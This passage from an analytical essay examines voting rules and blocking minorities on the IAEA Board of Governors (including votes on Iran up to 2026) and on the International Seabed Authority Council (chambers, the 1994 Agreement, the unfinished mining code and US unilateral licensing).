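Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia and Nepal have also joined groups since 2023, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan's Efforts*. The 12 states still outside any group are Israel, Laos, four Central Asian countries (Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) and six Pacific ones (Fiji, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga and Vanuatu). Of these, only Israel, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan have accepted the 1999 amendment, although it would assign all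 12 to an area.

### The Board since September 2026

The General Conference elects 11 members to the Board each year. It elected the latest 11 on 17 September 2026 (Yicai, *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国*, 2026), and they joined the members elected a year earlier (IAEA, 2025).

| Basis of the seat | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Designated for one year | 13 | Normally include the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and India |
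| Elected in 2025, until 2027 | 11 | Include Belgium, Chile, Jordan, Lithuania, Niger, Peru and the Philippines |
| Elected in 2026, until 2028 | 11 | Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia, Sweden |

Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons, those in the first row, normally receive designated seats every year. Of the other three, Pakistan did not win an elected seat in 2025 or 2026, Israel belongs to no area, and North Korea left the agency in 1994. With the usual designations, the Board therefore has six members with nuclear weapons and 29 without. The six hold half of the 12 votes needed to block a two-thirds decision.

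However, not all of the 29 are excluded states, because a state without nuclear weapons can still be a privileged member in civil nuclear technology. Seven of them hold designated seats for their technological standing, and some of the elected members also have nuclear industries.

Brazil's election also shows how a state can stay on the Board without a permanent seat. Under the Statute, as published by the IAEA, a member leaving an elected seat cannot immediately be elected to another, but it can move to a designated seat and later back to an elected one. In 1957 and 1973 Brazil had a designated seat and Argentina an elected one, while in 1963 Argentina had the designated seat and Brazil the elected one. Two countries that alternate like this can both serve continuously, while their neighbours compete for the remaining elected seats.

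### Competence and self-perpetuation

The main arguments for designation are competence and continuity. In 1969 Italy's delegate said the Statute was originally meant to combine geographical representation with the need for the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously", and India's delegate welcomed this account. Governors have to judge technical questions about reactors and nuclear material, and a government with its own nuclear programme can call on people who work with both. The agency also needs these states to cooperate. Because every area gets at least one designated seat, the system has also kept some developing countries on the Board.

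Since 2015, Iran's delegates have attacked the Board's designated members as a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". The description fits the procedure, because the outgoing Board chooses the designated members, most of whom already sit on it. The early record also supports it. All ten states that held seats for advanced technology in 1957 also held them in 1973, along with two more, although Brazil had lost its seat to Argentina in 1963 before returning. South Africa later lost its seat because of apartheid, not because its technology had fallen behind.

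A stable list could also mean that the same countries stayed ahead, since nuclear programmes take decades to build. But this is hard to tell, because the Board has never adopted a way to measure who is most advanced. An expert group that worked on this from 1995 found what the Board's chair called "a fair measure of support" for its criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. Egypt's 1956 demand that countries claiming superiority should prove it therefore remains unmet. Some designated members also have to lead only their own area, which may be a much lower standard than leading the world.

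Elected governors have less time to learn the work partly because their countries have to leave the Board after two years, which weakens the argument from continuity. The 1977 proposal would have lifted the ban on immediate re-election, and a group of developing countries pointed out that no other international organisation had one. The United States and Canada opposed lifting it, thereby defending a rule that made elected members less experienced than designated ones. Without the ban, though, the larger countries in each area might have kept their elected seats for years, and the smaller ones would have waited even longer for a turn.

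## What the atomic agency's Board can and cannot decide, 1957 to 2026

With the usual designations, states without nuclear weapons hold 29 of the Board's 35 votes. If they all agreed, they could pass or block anything on its agenda. But the Board cannot decide anything about the other six members' arsenals, because neither the Statute nor any treaty gives it that power. Its most serious decisions concern states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

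### Powers and majorities

The Statute puts the Board in charge of the agency's work, "subject to its responsibilities to the General Conference". Excluded states have their largest majority in the Conference, where every member has a vote, but the Conference can rarely overrule the Board. The Conference can discuss anything the Statute covers and make recommendations. It can send a budget back but cannot write its own, and it can reject the Board's choice of Director General, who heads the staff, but cannot appoint someone else.

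| Decision | Majority on the Board | Refusals that block if all 35 vote | Result of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a safeguards agreement, which sets the terms of inspection in a country | Simple | 18 | No agreement |
| Find a state in non-compliance, or report it to the UN Security Council | Simple | 18 | No finding or report |
| Approve technical cooperation, such as help with a reactor or a cancer clinic | Simple | 18 | No help from the agency |
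| Recommend that the Conference suspend a member's rights | Simple | 18 | The member keeps its rights |
| Set the amount of the budget | Two-thirds | 12 | No budget goes to the Conference |
| Appoint the Director General | Two-thirds | 12 | No appointment |

The Statute requires a two-thirds majority on the Board only for the budget. The Board can extend that requirement to other questions by a simple majority, and it has done so in its rules of procedure for the choice of Director General.

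That rule let a minority delay an appointment for about three months in 2009. Most Western governments backed the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, and many developing countries backed Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. Neither reached two-thirds in March. Amano won in July with 23 votes, on a ballot in which one member abstained. If that member had voted against him, he would have needed 24.

The Statute requires the Board to consider a technical cooperation project's usefulness and safety, whether the country could get help elsewhere, and "the special needs of the under-developed areas of the world". Excluded states have the votes to approve such projects but cannot make anyone pay for them, because the money comes mainly from voluntary contributions.

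The quorum rule also affects how much influence a seat gives. The Board needs two-thirds of its members, or 24, present to take any decision, so twelve governors could block even a simple-majority decision by staying away. They did not try this in any of the cases below, and a boycott would also hold up decisions that the absent states want, including help for their own projects.

Under the other rule, a member loses its vote if its unpaid contributions equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two years, unless the Conference accepts that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. Because of this rule, Paraguay and Venezuela, both on the Board in June 2025, could comment but not vote on whether Iran had broken its obligations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one member could not take part in another vote on Iran in September 2026 for the same reason.

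### Inspection as a duty and as an offer

In 1957 the agency had no general right to inspect countries. Under its Statute, it applies safeguards to projects it has helped with and to activities for which a state requests them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty changed this for most countries. It requires states without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. This covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whether or not the agency supplied it.

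The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. Instead of a comprehensive agreement, each has signed a *voluntary-offer agreement*. Britain's was the first to take effect, in 1978, and China's the last, in 1989. Each government lists the civil facilities it is willing to open, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The government can later remove a facility from the list, and it never has to include weapons plants.

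The Board approves these agreements, so in principle it could have rejected them as inadequate. But rejection would have left inspectors with less access, and the weapon states could have carried on as they were. Because the treaty did not require more inspection, having no agreement suited the privileged members, and the excluded states' votes gave them no bargaining power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept inspection only at particular sites.

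When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the breach to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials. The Security Council, where the five recognised weapon states have permanent seats and vetoes, decides on sanctions.

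The Board has found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements. All six had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. A weapon state could in theory breach its voluntary-offer agreement, but only at a civil facility it had chosen to open to inspection.

### South Africa loses its seat, 1977

South Africa still had the most advanced nuclear programme in Africa in 1977, but African governments wanted it off the Board because of apartheid. That June the outgoing Board designated Egypt in its place, by 19 votes to 13 with one abstention. Western governments opposed the change because the Statute contained nothing about a country's racial policies.

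Egypt succeeded only because the vote required a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would have required 22 of the 32 votes cast, three more than Egypt received. The Western states' "blocking third", which Belgium later wanted to preserve, could not block a question decided by simple majority.

This went further than a veto, because excluded states and their allies won a decision against a privileged member. The decision had little effect on South Africa's nuclear programme. South Africa lost its vote but kept its technology, went on enriching uranium at a plant closed to inspectors, and built six nuclear weapons. It dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, as apartheid was ending.

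A privileged member that loses a vote can also stop participating. In September 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the General Conference narrowly rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegation walked out, and the United States, the agency's largest contributor, suspended its participation for several months.

### The fuel reserves, 2009 to 2010

Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium. The plants that produce it can also produce uranium for bombs, so states with enrichment technology have long wanted fewer countries to build them. One idea was a fuel reserve that a country could buy from if its usual supplier cut it off for political reasons. Countries with a guaranteed supply would have less need for enrichment plants of their own.

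Many developing states suspected that they would eventually have to give up the right to enrich in return for the guarantee. When the Board discussed several such plans in June 2009, these states refused to endorse further work on them, and the Board moved on without a decision. Their objections were enough without a vote because the sponsors wanted broad support for plans meant to reassure the countries that were objecting.

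On 27 November 2009 the Board approved Russia's own plan, for a reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, by 23 votes to 8, with three abstentions. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against. On 3 December 2010 the Board voted 28 to 0 to approve a bank that the agency would own. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent.

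Developing states delayed the Russian reserve by about five months and the agency's bank by about eighteen months. The second delay won them a concession in the 2010 resolution, which affirmed that members' rights to develop their own fuel production would remain intact. This probably helps explain why nobody voted against it. Donors paid to set up the bank, so its supporters did not need the two-thirds majority that a budget increase would have required.

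The excluded states split over the scheme according to their technology, and those closest to mastering enrichment resisted most. Brazil and Pakistan had enrichment plants, and Argentina and South Africa had enriched uranium in the past. A poor state with no prospect of building a plant had less to lose from the scheme and possibly some fuel to gain.

### Iran before the Board, 2005 to 2026

In 2003 inspectors established that Iran had hidden enrichment work for many years. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. Only Venezuela voted against, while Russia, China, Brazil, South Africa and eight others abstained. On 4 February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. This time Russia and China voted in favour, as did Brazil, Egypt and India. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa abstained.

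The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran did not comply, passed a series of sanctions resolutions. A 2015 agreement suspended these resolutions, but they came back into force in 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

By then the Board had taken up Iran's case again several times, mainly over traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. The main votes were as follows.

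| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 17 November 2022 | Rebuke for not cooperating | 26 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 21 November 2024 | Censure for not cooperating fully | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
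| 20 November 2025 | Demand for information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 June 2026 | Further demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Russia and China opposed all six resolutions listed from 2022 onwards. Burkina Faso joined them in 2024 and in June 2025, and Niger did so in the three votes after that. Support fell from 26 members, as reported in USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, to 19, as reported in USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, partly because every elected seat had changed hands between the two votes.

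The last three votes are easier to compare because the same 35 states sat on the Board for all of them. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that 19 members voted in favour in November 2025 and 12 abstained. By September 2026, 23 were in favour and eight abstained, while the number of opponents was unchanged. At least four members switched to supporting the resolutions in less than ten months. During that time, Iran continued to keep inspectors away from the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The members may have changed their votes for that reason or because Western governments pressed them harder, and the totals fit either explanation.

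Israel began bombing Iran the day after the Board's June 2025 finding, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The timing does not show that the finding caused the bombing, but it made the finding much more sensitive for governments that had supported it.

Under the Statute the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but there is no deadline, and the majority has treated the timing as its own choice. The Board waited more than four months after its 2005 finding of non-compliance and almost fifteen months after its 2025 one. In June 2026 it adopted a resolution that left the "timing and content" of a report for later, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The sponsors could use the threat of a report to press Iran, while states that disliked the idea of reporting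 Iran could support a milder text and hope never to have to vote on a report.

Iran's supporters could neither veto nor delay the decision. They needed 17 of the 34 votes available that September to block it if all were cast, but they had only three. The eight abstentions only lowered the threshold for passing the resolution to 14 votes.

The Security Council's response depended much more on two privileged members, Russia and China, than on the excluded states. In 2006 both had voted for the report, and the Council acted. In 2026 both voted against it, and the Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act because either country could veto action there. On the agency's Board, each country's vote had counted no more than Niger's.

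The report did not get inspectors into the bombed sites either. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still urging Iran to let inspectors back in. In the previous quarter, the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran had answered earlier resolutions by reducing what the agency could see or by enriching more. After the November 2022 resolution, it began enriching uranium to 60 percent at a second, deeply buried site, and after the November 2025 resolution, it cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections.

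### Whether excluded states vote as a bloc

The June 2025 finding is the best test because every member's position is known. Pakistan held an elected seat, so seven states with nuclear weapons were on the Board, one more than usual.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | No vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons (7) | United States, Britain, France | Russia, China | India, Pakistan | None |
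| Other members from Europe, with Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia (13) | 12 | None | Armenia | None |
| Other members from Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia (15) | Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador, Morocco | Burkina Faso | Algeria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Indonesia, South Africa, Thailand | Paraguay, Venezuela |

The 28 states without nuclear weapons did not vote as a bloc. Sixteen voted for the finding, one voted against, nine abstained and two had no vote. Germany and Japan, which have large nuclear industries or long experience of them, have little in common with Burkina Faso beyond not having nuclear weapons. The states in the last row look more like a bloc, since most of those that could vote abstained, but abstaining together shows only weak solidarity.

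The 13 states in that row with a vote could have stopped the finding, but only if all of them had joined Russia and China, both privileged members, in voting no. The result would then have been 15 to 15, and a tied proposal fails. However, Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco wanted the finding to pass, or at least were willing to vote for it.

The report to the Security Council in September 2026 had even broader sponsorship. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) lists 13 co-sponsors besides the four governments that introduced the resolution, among them Argentina, Chile, Peru and Romania. All 17 sat on the Board, according to the IAEA's list of members for that year. Assuming they all voted for their own text, they supplied 17 of its 23 votes. Of the other 18 members, six supported it, eight abstained, three opposed it and one could not vote. The sponsors were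 half of the 34 members with a vote, so the other 17 could have forced a tie only if they had all voted against.

Changing the Statute to require a two-thirds majority would have given the abstainers more power, but only if they had been willing to vote no. Twelve votes against would then have blocked the finding of June 2025, which 14 members with a vote declined to support. In September 2026 only 11 declined to support the report, one fewer than the number needed to block it.

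### China and the submarines

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced that Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia has no nuclear weapons and is bound by a comprehensive safeguards agreement. These agreements let a state remove nuclear material from ordinary inspection while using it for a military purpose other than weapons, such as powering a submarine. The state must first make an arrangement with the agency. No state had yet made one, and critics worried that others could use the same exemption to hide material for a bomb.

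China objected that the plan would transfer tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. In November 2021 it had the Board add the plan to its agenda as a separate item, and it raised the subject again at later quarterly meetings. Governors spoke for and against the plan, but the Board took no decision, and the three countries continued their preparations. At the General Conference in September 2022, China proposed a resolution criticising the plan but withdrew it for lack of support.

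China has a designated seat on the Board, a nuclear arsenal and a Security Council veto, but it could only comment on the plan to sell submarines. Excluded states that shared its concerns could do no more. The Board cannot forbid such a sale, so the plan would go ahead by default, and no blocking minority could stop it.

Commenting still had some value because it forced the three governments to answer questions in front of the agency's members every few months and gave other states time to form a view before the arrangement with Australia came to the Board. The agreement's wording leaves room for dispute over whether the Board must approve that arrangement or merely receive it. If approval is required, a simple majority could decide the matter, and China would need 17 other members of a full Board to vote with it to be sure of blocking the arrangement.

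### Legitimacy, or policing the weak

The Board's defenders argue that having so many members without nuclear weapons makes inspection more than an imposition by the great powers. After the vote of September 2026, the American ambassador hoped that Security Council discussion would "underscore the collective will of the broader international community". States such as Peru and Morocco have their own good reason to want inspectors in other countries, because a neighbour's secret bomb would threaten them more than the American bomb, which has existed since 1945. If such states judge the evidence for themselves and find against Iran, Iran cannot easily dismiss the result as the opinion of four Western governments.

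*New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV, describes the report to the Security Council as the "weaponization of nuclear oversight". After the November 2025 vote, Iran's foreign ministry claimed that the United States and its European allies had pressured other Board members, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Iran accuses US and its European allies of weaponizing IAEA*. Some pressure is likely, because governments lobby before every contested vote. But the claim comes from the accused state, and it doesn't explain why so many countries that depend on Western trade and aid felt free to abstain.

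The charge has stronger grounds in what the Board did not decide. Russia's envoy in Vienna, quoted by Шафирко in *Россия, КНР и Нигер выступили против резолюции МАГАТЭ по Ирану*, complained that the agency had not condemned the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the Board could have condemned the strikes, as it had condemned Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor within days in June 1981. In 2025 a condemnation lacked the votes, and many of the missing votes belonged to excluded states.

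The Board has also been lenient with some excluded states. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small quantity of uranium, a little of it to nearly weapons-grade levels. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea had cooperated with inspectors and the quantities were tiny, which were good reasons to treat it differently from Iran. But it was also an American ally, and because the Statute does not grade violations by seriousness, nobody can check which consideration mattered more.

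Policing the weak is the better of the two descriptions of what comes before the Board. The treaty subjects one group of states to findings of non-compliance and leaves the other group's weapons outside the inspectors' reach, and no distribution of seats can change that. Mayhew quotes Denmark's warning, during the talks of 1956, of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Denmark was worried about the seats, but the treaty created a larger division in 1968.

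The voting fits the legitimacy reading better. Excluded states have supported, opposed and abstained on resolutions on Iran in changing numbers, and in 1977 they defeated Western governments. They also chose to join the treaty, in most cases decades ago. They can leave it on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, but few have wanted to. A state with no plans to build a bomb may find inspections at home acceptable in return for inspections next door, even when the states with the largest arsenals bear almost none of the burden.

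## A council redesigned to win over the technology holders: the seabed authority, 1982 to 2026

Governments designed the International Seabed Authority before anyone had begun commercial mining of the deep seabed, whereas the first nuclear powers had built their bombs before the IAEA's Board first met. Developing states used their numbers to write rules that suited them. Most of the industrial states that could build the mining machinery refused to join or held back. In 1994 the developing states accepted new rules to bring those industrial states in.

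The minerals lie on the ocean floor in potato-sized lumps called nodules, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The main target for miners is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind", and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea made this treaty law. No state may claim any of this seabed, and states must fairly share the financial benefits of mining it. Under the Convention, anyone who wants to mine there needs a contract from the Authority, which is based in Jamaica and has more than 170 members. Each member has one vote in the Assembly, and a Council of 36 members handles contracts and rules.

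### Why the United States refused in 1982

The Convention gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise. Member states had to help pay for its first mine, and private miners had to be ready to sell it their technology. The treaty limited seabed production to protect developing countries that export the same metals from mines on land. A later conference could change the seabed rules for all members if three-quarters of them agreed. President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign.

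American negotiators also objected to the voting rules. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, cites their complaint that the Authority did not give a "proportionate voice" to the countries its decisions affected most. The United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority* required a two-thirds vote of the Council for some questions of substance and three-quarters for others. If all 36 members vote, 13 can block a two-thirds decision and 10 can block a three-quarters one.

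In 1995, Wolfrum expected Western states to hold eight to ten seats and developing states 22 to 25. The seats had hardly changed since 1982. With eight or nine seats, Western states could not have blocked either kind of decision on their own, while 24 developing states could have passed anything that needed two-thirds. The complaint therefore had some basis, at least if each side voted as a bloc.

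The Convention's rules on individual applications were much more favorable to miners. If the Authority's technical commission recommended an application, the Council could reject it only by a consensus of members other than the states behind it, so one other friendly government could save it. But the miner also needed permission to produce, and when there were more applicants than the production limit allowed, the Council would choose among them by a three-quarters majority.

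### The bargain of 1994

By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the Convention, and all but one were developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The treaty would take effect that November. Without the industrial states, the Authority would have had little money and few members able to mine the seabed, so the developing states' majority would have had little mining to govern.

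After four years of informal talks, governments agreed on a second treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict. Members no longer have to finance the Enterprise's mine, and the Enterprise and developing states must seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. The Agreement also removed the production limits and the conference that could have changed the rules over a member's objection. It needed 40 states to take effect, including at least seven of those behind the early exploration ventures, five of them developed, so those states could have blocked it by staying out.

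The voting rules changed as follows.

| Council decision | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most questions of substance | Two-thirds or three-quarters, depending on the subject | Two-thirds, unless a majority in any one chamber opposes |
| Adopt the rules for mining | Consensus | Consensus |
| Approve an application without the commission's recommendation | Three-quarters | Two-thirds, unless a majority in any one chamber opposes |
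| Reject an application the commission recommended | Consensus, without the states behind the application | Two-thirds, with a majority in every chamber |

The United States also got a guaranteed seat if it joined. The 1982 text gave that seat to the largest consumer of the minerals. The new text gives it to the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention took effect, which can only be the United States. Wolfrum compares this to permanent membership of the Security Council. Under the old wording, the seat would now go to China, which accounted for 50.6 percent of world consumption by value in 2020–2024, compared with 4.3 percent for the United States, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Indicative list of member states of the ISA* (2026).

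Most American allies accepted the offer. The International Seabed Authority's *Election to fill vacancies in the Council* (2026) lists Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Canada and Australia as members. The United States signed the Agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never approved it. Italy has promised to give up its Council seat if the United States joins, and the July decision re-electing Italy restated that promise (International Seabed Authority, 2026).

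### Thirty-six seats and four chambers

The 1994 Agreement allocates Council seats by interest as well as by region. The International Seabed Authority's *The Council* lists the members for 2026.

| Group | Basis of the seat | Seats | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | China, Italy, Japan, Russia |
| B | Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | France, Germany, India, South Korea |
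| C | Major exporters from mines at home | 4 | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa |
| D | Developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries | 6 | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Lesotho, Nauru, Uganda |
| E | Regional balance across the whole Council | 18 | 14 developing states, with Britain, Norway, Poland and Spain |

Each interest group nominates only as many candidates as it has seats, so the Assembly does little more than confirm them. A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one. China and India are on the Authority's lists for all four groups, but China sits with the consumers and India with the investors.

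Groups A, B and C are each a *chamber*, a group with its own vote. The developing states in Groups D and E together form a fourth chamber, which had 20 members in 2026, counting Singapore and Costa Rica as developing. Britain, Norway, Poland and Spain belonged to no chamber, so their votes counted only towards the Council's total.

The Council must first try to reach consensus. If it cannot, a proposal on a question of substance needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. This rule is slightly easier to satisfy than the one Bräuninger analysed, which requires a majority in favour in every group, because a chamber of four that splits evenly does not block an ordinary proposal.

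Even if all the developing states on the Council had voted together in 2026, they could not have passed a proposal that the other 12 members opposed. The 20 in the fourth chamber, together with China, India, Chile and South Africa, had 24 votes, exactly two-thirds of the Council. But Italy, Japan and Russia were a majority of Group A, and France, Germany and South Korea were a majority of Group B, so either trio could have blocked the proposal.

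Without the chambers, blocking a decision would take 13 votes. With them, the privileged members need only three votes, from either the consumers' chamber or the investors' chamber, while the excluded developing states still need 11 of the 20 votes in theirs.

Some states can speak in the Council but not vote. The regional groups' agreed shares add up to 37 seats, one more than the Council has, so each year one group usually gives up a seat and may send a non-voting member instead. The African group will give up a seat in 2027. Members of the Authority outside the Council can also attend and speak when they ask to, or when a matter particularly affects them.

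### How a mining application passes without a vote

The 1994 Agreement kept the rule that a mining application recommended by the Legal and Technical Commission is approved unless the Council rejects it in time. A treaty on frontier AI could use the same rule. A company applies with the backing of a member state, its sponsor. The Commission, a body of experts elected by the Council, reviews the application first and decides by simple majority. If it recommends approval, the Council normally has 60 days to reject the application, though it can extend that period.

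To reject the application, the Council needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority in every chamber, so a tie in any one chamber prevents rejection. The numbers below assume that all 36 members vote.

| Aim | Votes needed in a chamber of four | Votes needed in the developing states' chamber of 20 | Votes needed anywhere on the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an ordinary proposal | 3 | 11 | 13 |
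| Save a recommended application from rejection | 2 | 10 | 13 |

Suppose all 20 members of the developing states' chamber want to stop a mine that the Commission has recommended. They also need nine votes from the other chambers, three from each. In 2026 the four members of the investors' chamber were France, Germany, India and South Korea, and any two of them could have let the mine go ahead by voting against rejection. A single investor could also block rejection by voting against it if the other three abstained.

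This rule protects miners a little less than the 1982 version, under which a single friendly government could have prevented the rejection of a recommended application. The United States and its allies gained more from the end of the production limits and from the chambers' power to block ordinary proposals.

Excluded states have a better chance of stopping a mine before the Commission recommends it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) puts the Commission's membership at 41, so if all members vote, 21 votes against an application prevent a recommendation. Without a recommendation, the Council can approve the application only by its ordinary rule, which lets 11 votes in the developing states' chamber stop it. However, the Commission's members are supposed to judge applications on technical grounds, and a government cannot count on their votes as it can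 on its own vote in the Council.

Once a mine is running, the default again favours the miner. The Council can order a halt to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, but the order needs an ordinary vote, which three investors can block. The Assembly, where excluded states have their largest majority, cannot order a halt itself, because on any matter the Council also handles, and on the budget, it can only accept the Council's recommendation or send it back.

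### The unfinished mining code

Excluded states have the most power over the rules for commercial mining, known as the mining code. The Council adopts these rules by consensus, so any one of its 36 members can block them with a formal objection. The 1994 Agreement kept the 1982 treaty's consensus requirement but added a deadline. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can require the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under the treaty's general principles.

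Nauru, now also known as Naoero, triggered this deadline in 2021. The island has about 12,000 people and no mining technology, but it sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. The Council declared that nobody should mine commercially before the rules were in place and aimed to adopt them in 2025. Members disagreed about whether the treaty let them refuse an application in the meantime. If it does not, the veto over the rules can only delay mining once a company applies.

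The Council missed its own target too. It finished a second reading of the draft code in July 2025, but IISD's *ISA Council to engage in intersessional work on deep sea mining code* (2025) describes a text still full of brackets, which mark wording that members have not agreed on. In March 2026, members still disagreed over which minerals the code should cover and which technical standards had to come first, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–19 March 2026* (2026). Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the July session again ended without a code. The Council next meets in March and July 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

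By the end of July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or pause on mining until scientists know more about the deep sea. They include Brazil, Mexico and Britain, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). All three sat on the Council that year. None of them has to object formally while the talks continue, because the Authority has so far not allowed anyone to mine commercially without a mining code.

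The delay also harms the other side. The chair of the Legal and Technical Commission told the Council that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than they had planned and blamed the missing rules. Nauru wants mining to start and Britain wants to wait, so this is not a dispute between rich and poor states. Wolfrum predicted in 1995 that a state's interest in mining, or its concern for the marine environment, would probably explain its vote better than its regional bloc.

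### An American licence

In March 2025, while the Council was in session, The Metals Company's American subsidiary announced that it would apply to mine international waters under US law rather than wait for the code. The law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, predates the Convention. The following month, President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining "would constitute a violation of international law".

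The United States can take this route because it never accepted the treaty. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the country must still prevent pollution and assess likely environmental damage in advance, because these duties bind all states as customary law. Even if that is right, the Council has no vote on an American licence. The Council could ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion, and members discussed doing so in July 2026.

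At that session, the American delegate said that the government had announced only that it had received applications. By the end of September, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had certified The Metals Company's exploration application, and two conservation groups had sued because the agency had not published the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November, the company expected decisions on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). The Authority has no say over the separate exploration leases described in Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026),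 which cover American federal waters.

Excluded states have a direct interest in where the company mines, because the applications made outside the treaty overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority reserves for the Enterprise and for developing states. The African states objected in July 2026, and for once two of the largest privileged members, China and Russia, objected too. But none of them could do more than comment on the American applications.

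The Council has more leverage over the company's subsidiaries, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, which hold exploration contracts from the Authority. After their parent turned to the American system, the Commission opened an inquiry into whether they had broken their obligations (JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026)). Both subsidiaries sued the Authority over its procedure. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) identifies the suit as the first contentious case before the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. The judges issued provisional orders on 18 July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026)).

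NORI's contract came up for extension that same week. Greenpeace urged the Council to use the decision to respond to unilateral mining, and pointed out that data NORI had collected under the contract had gone into the American applications. But the 1994 Agreement requires the Council to extend a contract if the company has tried in good faith to do the work and could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if the economics do not yet justify mining. The Commission had recommended the extension, and the Council approved it, though several governments insisted that the decision should not prejudge the inquiry. NORI kept its exclusive rights from the Authority while its parent company waited for a decision from the US government.

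Developing states cannot easily take back what they conceded in 1994. An amendment to the seabed rules needs consensus on the Council, so any one member can block changes to the terms that were meant to bring in the United States.

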